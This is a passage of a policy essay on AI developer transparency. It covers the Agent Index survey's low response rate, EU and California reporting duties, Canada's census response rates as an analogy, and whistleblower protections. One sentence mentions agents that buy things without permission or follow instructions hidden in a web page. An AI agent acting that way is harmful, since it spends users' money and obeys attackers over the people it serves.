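The EU's lower threshold may cover a few more developers, especially Chinese ones that offer their models in Europe. It won't cover many agent builders, because under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model usually takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

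There are good reasons to exempt small companies from rules about catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it spares small companies unnecessary burdens, and a start-up selling a scheduling agent is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But the Agent Index also covers everyday risks, such as an agent that buys something without permission or follows instructions hidden in a web page. A small company's agent can cause these problems as easily as a large company's. The laws on frontier models don't require even OpenAI to publish how its agents' stop buttons work.

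Suppose the three clearly covered developers also had to answer the Agent Index's questions, and all did. If the other 19 continued to respond at 23%, the overall response rate would rise to only about a third.

### What happened when Canada made a survey voluntary

A legal duty to respond can make a large difference for the people or companies it does cover. In 2006, Canada sent one in five households a long census form that they were legally required to complete. The government replaced the form with a voluntary National Household Survey for 2011. The head of Statistics Canada, Munir Sheikh, resigned over the change, saying that a voluntary survey could not substitute for a mandatory census.

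| Year | Survey | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Compulsory long form | About 94% |
| 2011 | Voluntary survey | 69% |
| 2016 | Compulsory long form | About 98% |

The response rate for Statistics Canada's household survey fell by about 25 percentage points when the survey became voluntary in 2011, and recovered when the government made it compulsory again. No other change is likely to have caused both the fall and the recovery. In 2011, Statistics Canada also followed up with a random sample of the households that had not replied. Weighting these households to represent the others that had not replied raises the 2011 response rate to 77%.

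Statistics Canada had sent the voluntary survey to about one in three households to make up for the expected refusals. This gave it plenty of responses but could not remove nonresponse bias. Without assumptions about the households that didn't respond, the worst-case bounds on a percentage are 6 points wide at a 94% response rate and 31 points wide at 69%. The agency withheld the results for more than 1,100 of about 4,600 communities, mostly because too few households had responded.

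Most Canadian households still answered the voluntary survey, whereas most AI developers ignored the Agent Index, so a legal duty to respond could have an even larger effect on developers. But a company's lawyers can spend weeks finding the least informative answer that the law allows, while a household can answer a census question in seconds.

### Does a duty to report produce better answers?

Some evidence suggests that legal duties lead firms to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI did not return the institute's 2026 survey, so researchers would have known even less about the company without its framework. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on transparency than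 those that didn't, although more open companies may be more willing to sign.

A law can also punish lies, which an inventory cannot do. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith. The deterrent is modest, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties and far less for the largest. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

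One argument against relying on a legal duty is that it encourages vague answers. Because California can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside evaluators fits this incentive, though no public evidence shows that the incentive led to the wording. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The institute criticises some of the new frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

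Legal documents can also replace direct answers. When the institute asked about emergency plans, Anthropic linked to documents including the compliance framework it had written for laws like SB 53. A company that has already paid lawyers to write such a document may see little reason to fill in a questionnaire, even one that asks for something more specific.

Gujarat provides the strongest evidence that a legal duty to report doesn't ensure true answers. Its audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, yet 29% of the audits contained false reports of compliance. American plants' compulsory reports on toxic chemicals were also suspect. In both cases, the law produced reports, but independent measurements were needed to show whether they were reliable.

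On balance, a duty to report is worth having, but lawmakers should ask for checkable facts. A developer could answer a requirement to "describe the involvement of third-party evaluators" with general reassurance. A better law would require developers to report each evaluator's name, who paid it, which version of the model it received, when it tested that version, and any serious problem the developer had not fixed by release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 already contains much of this information, so the burden would be small. A regulator could then contact a random sample of the evaluators and compare their answers with the developer's.

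### What the law does for whistleblowers

Employees can expose false answers that outsiders would miss, but the laws protect them only in certain circumstances. According to the law firm Steptoe, a safety employee in California who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee makes an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

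California's special protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had fabricated a safety test would have to rely on more general employment law. The special protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists or academic researchers.

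The Illinois law also bans retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, former staff and contractors. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

Company policies could fill some of the gaps, but they need checking too. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect staff who take a serious concern to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest option, but its note mentions only government agencies that enforce the law. An engineer who finds a false statement in a system card therefore has much stronger legal protection when telling California's attorney general than when telling the researchers who compile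 an inventory.
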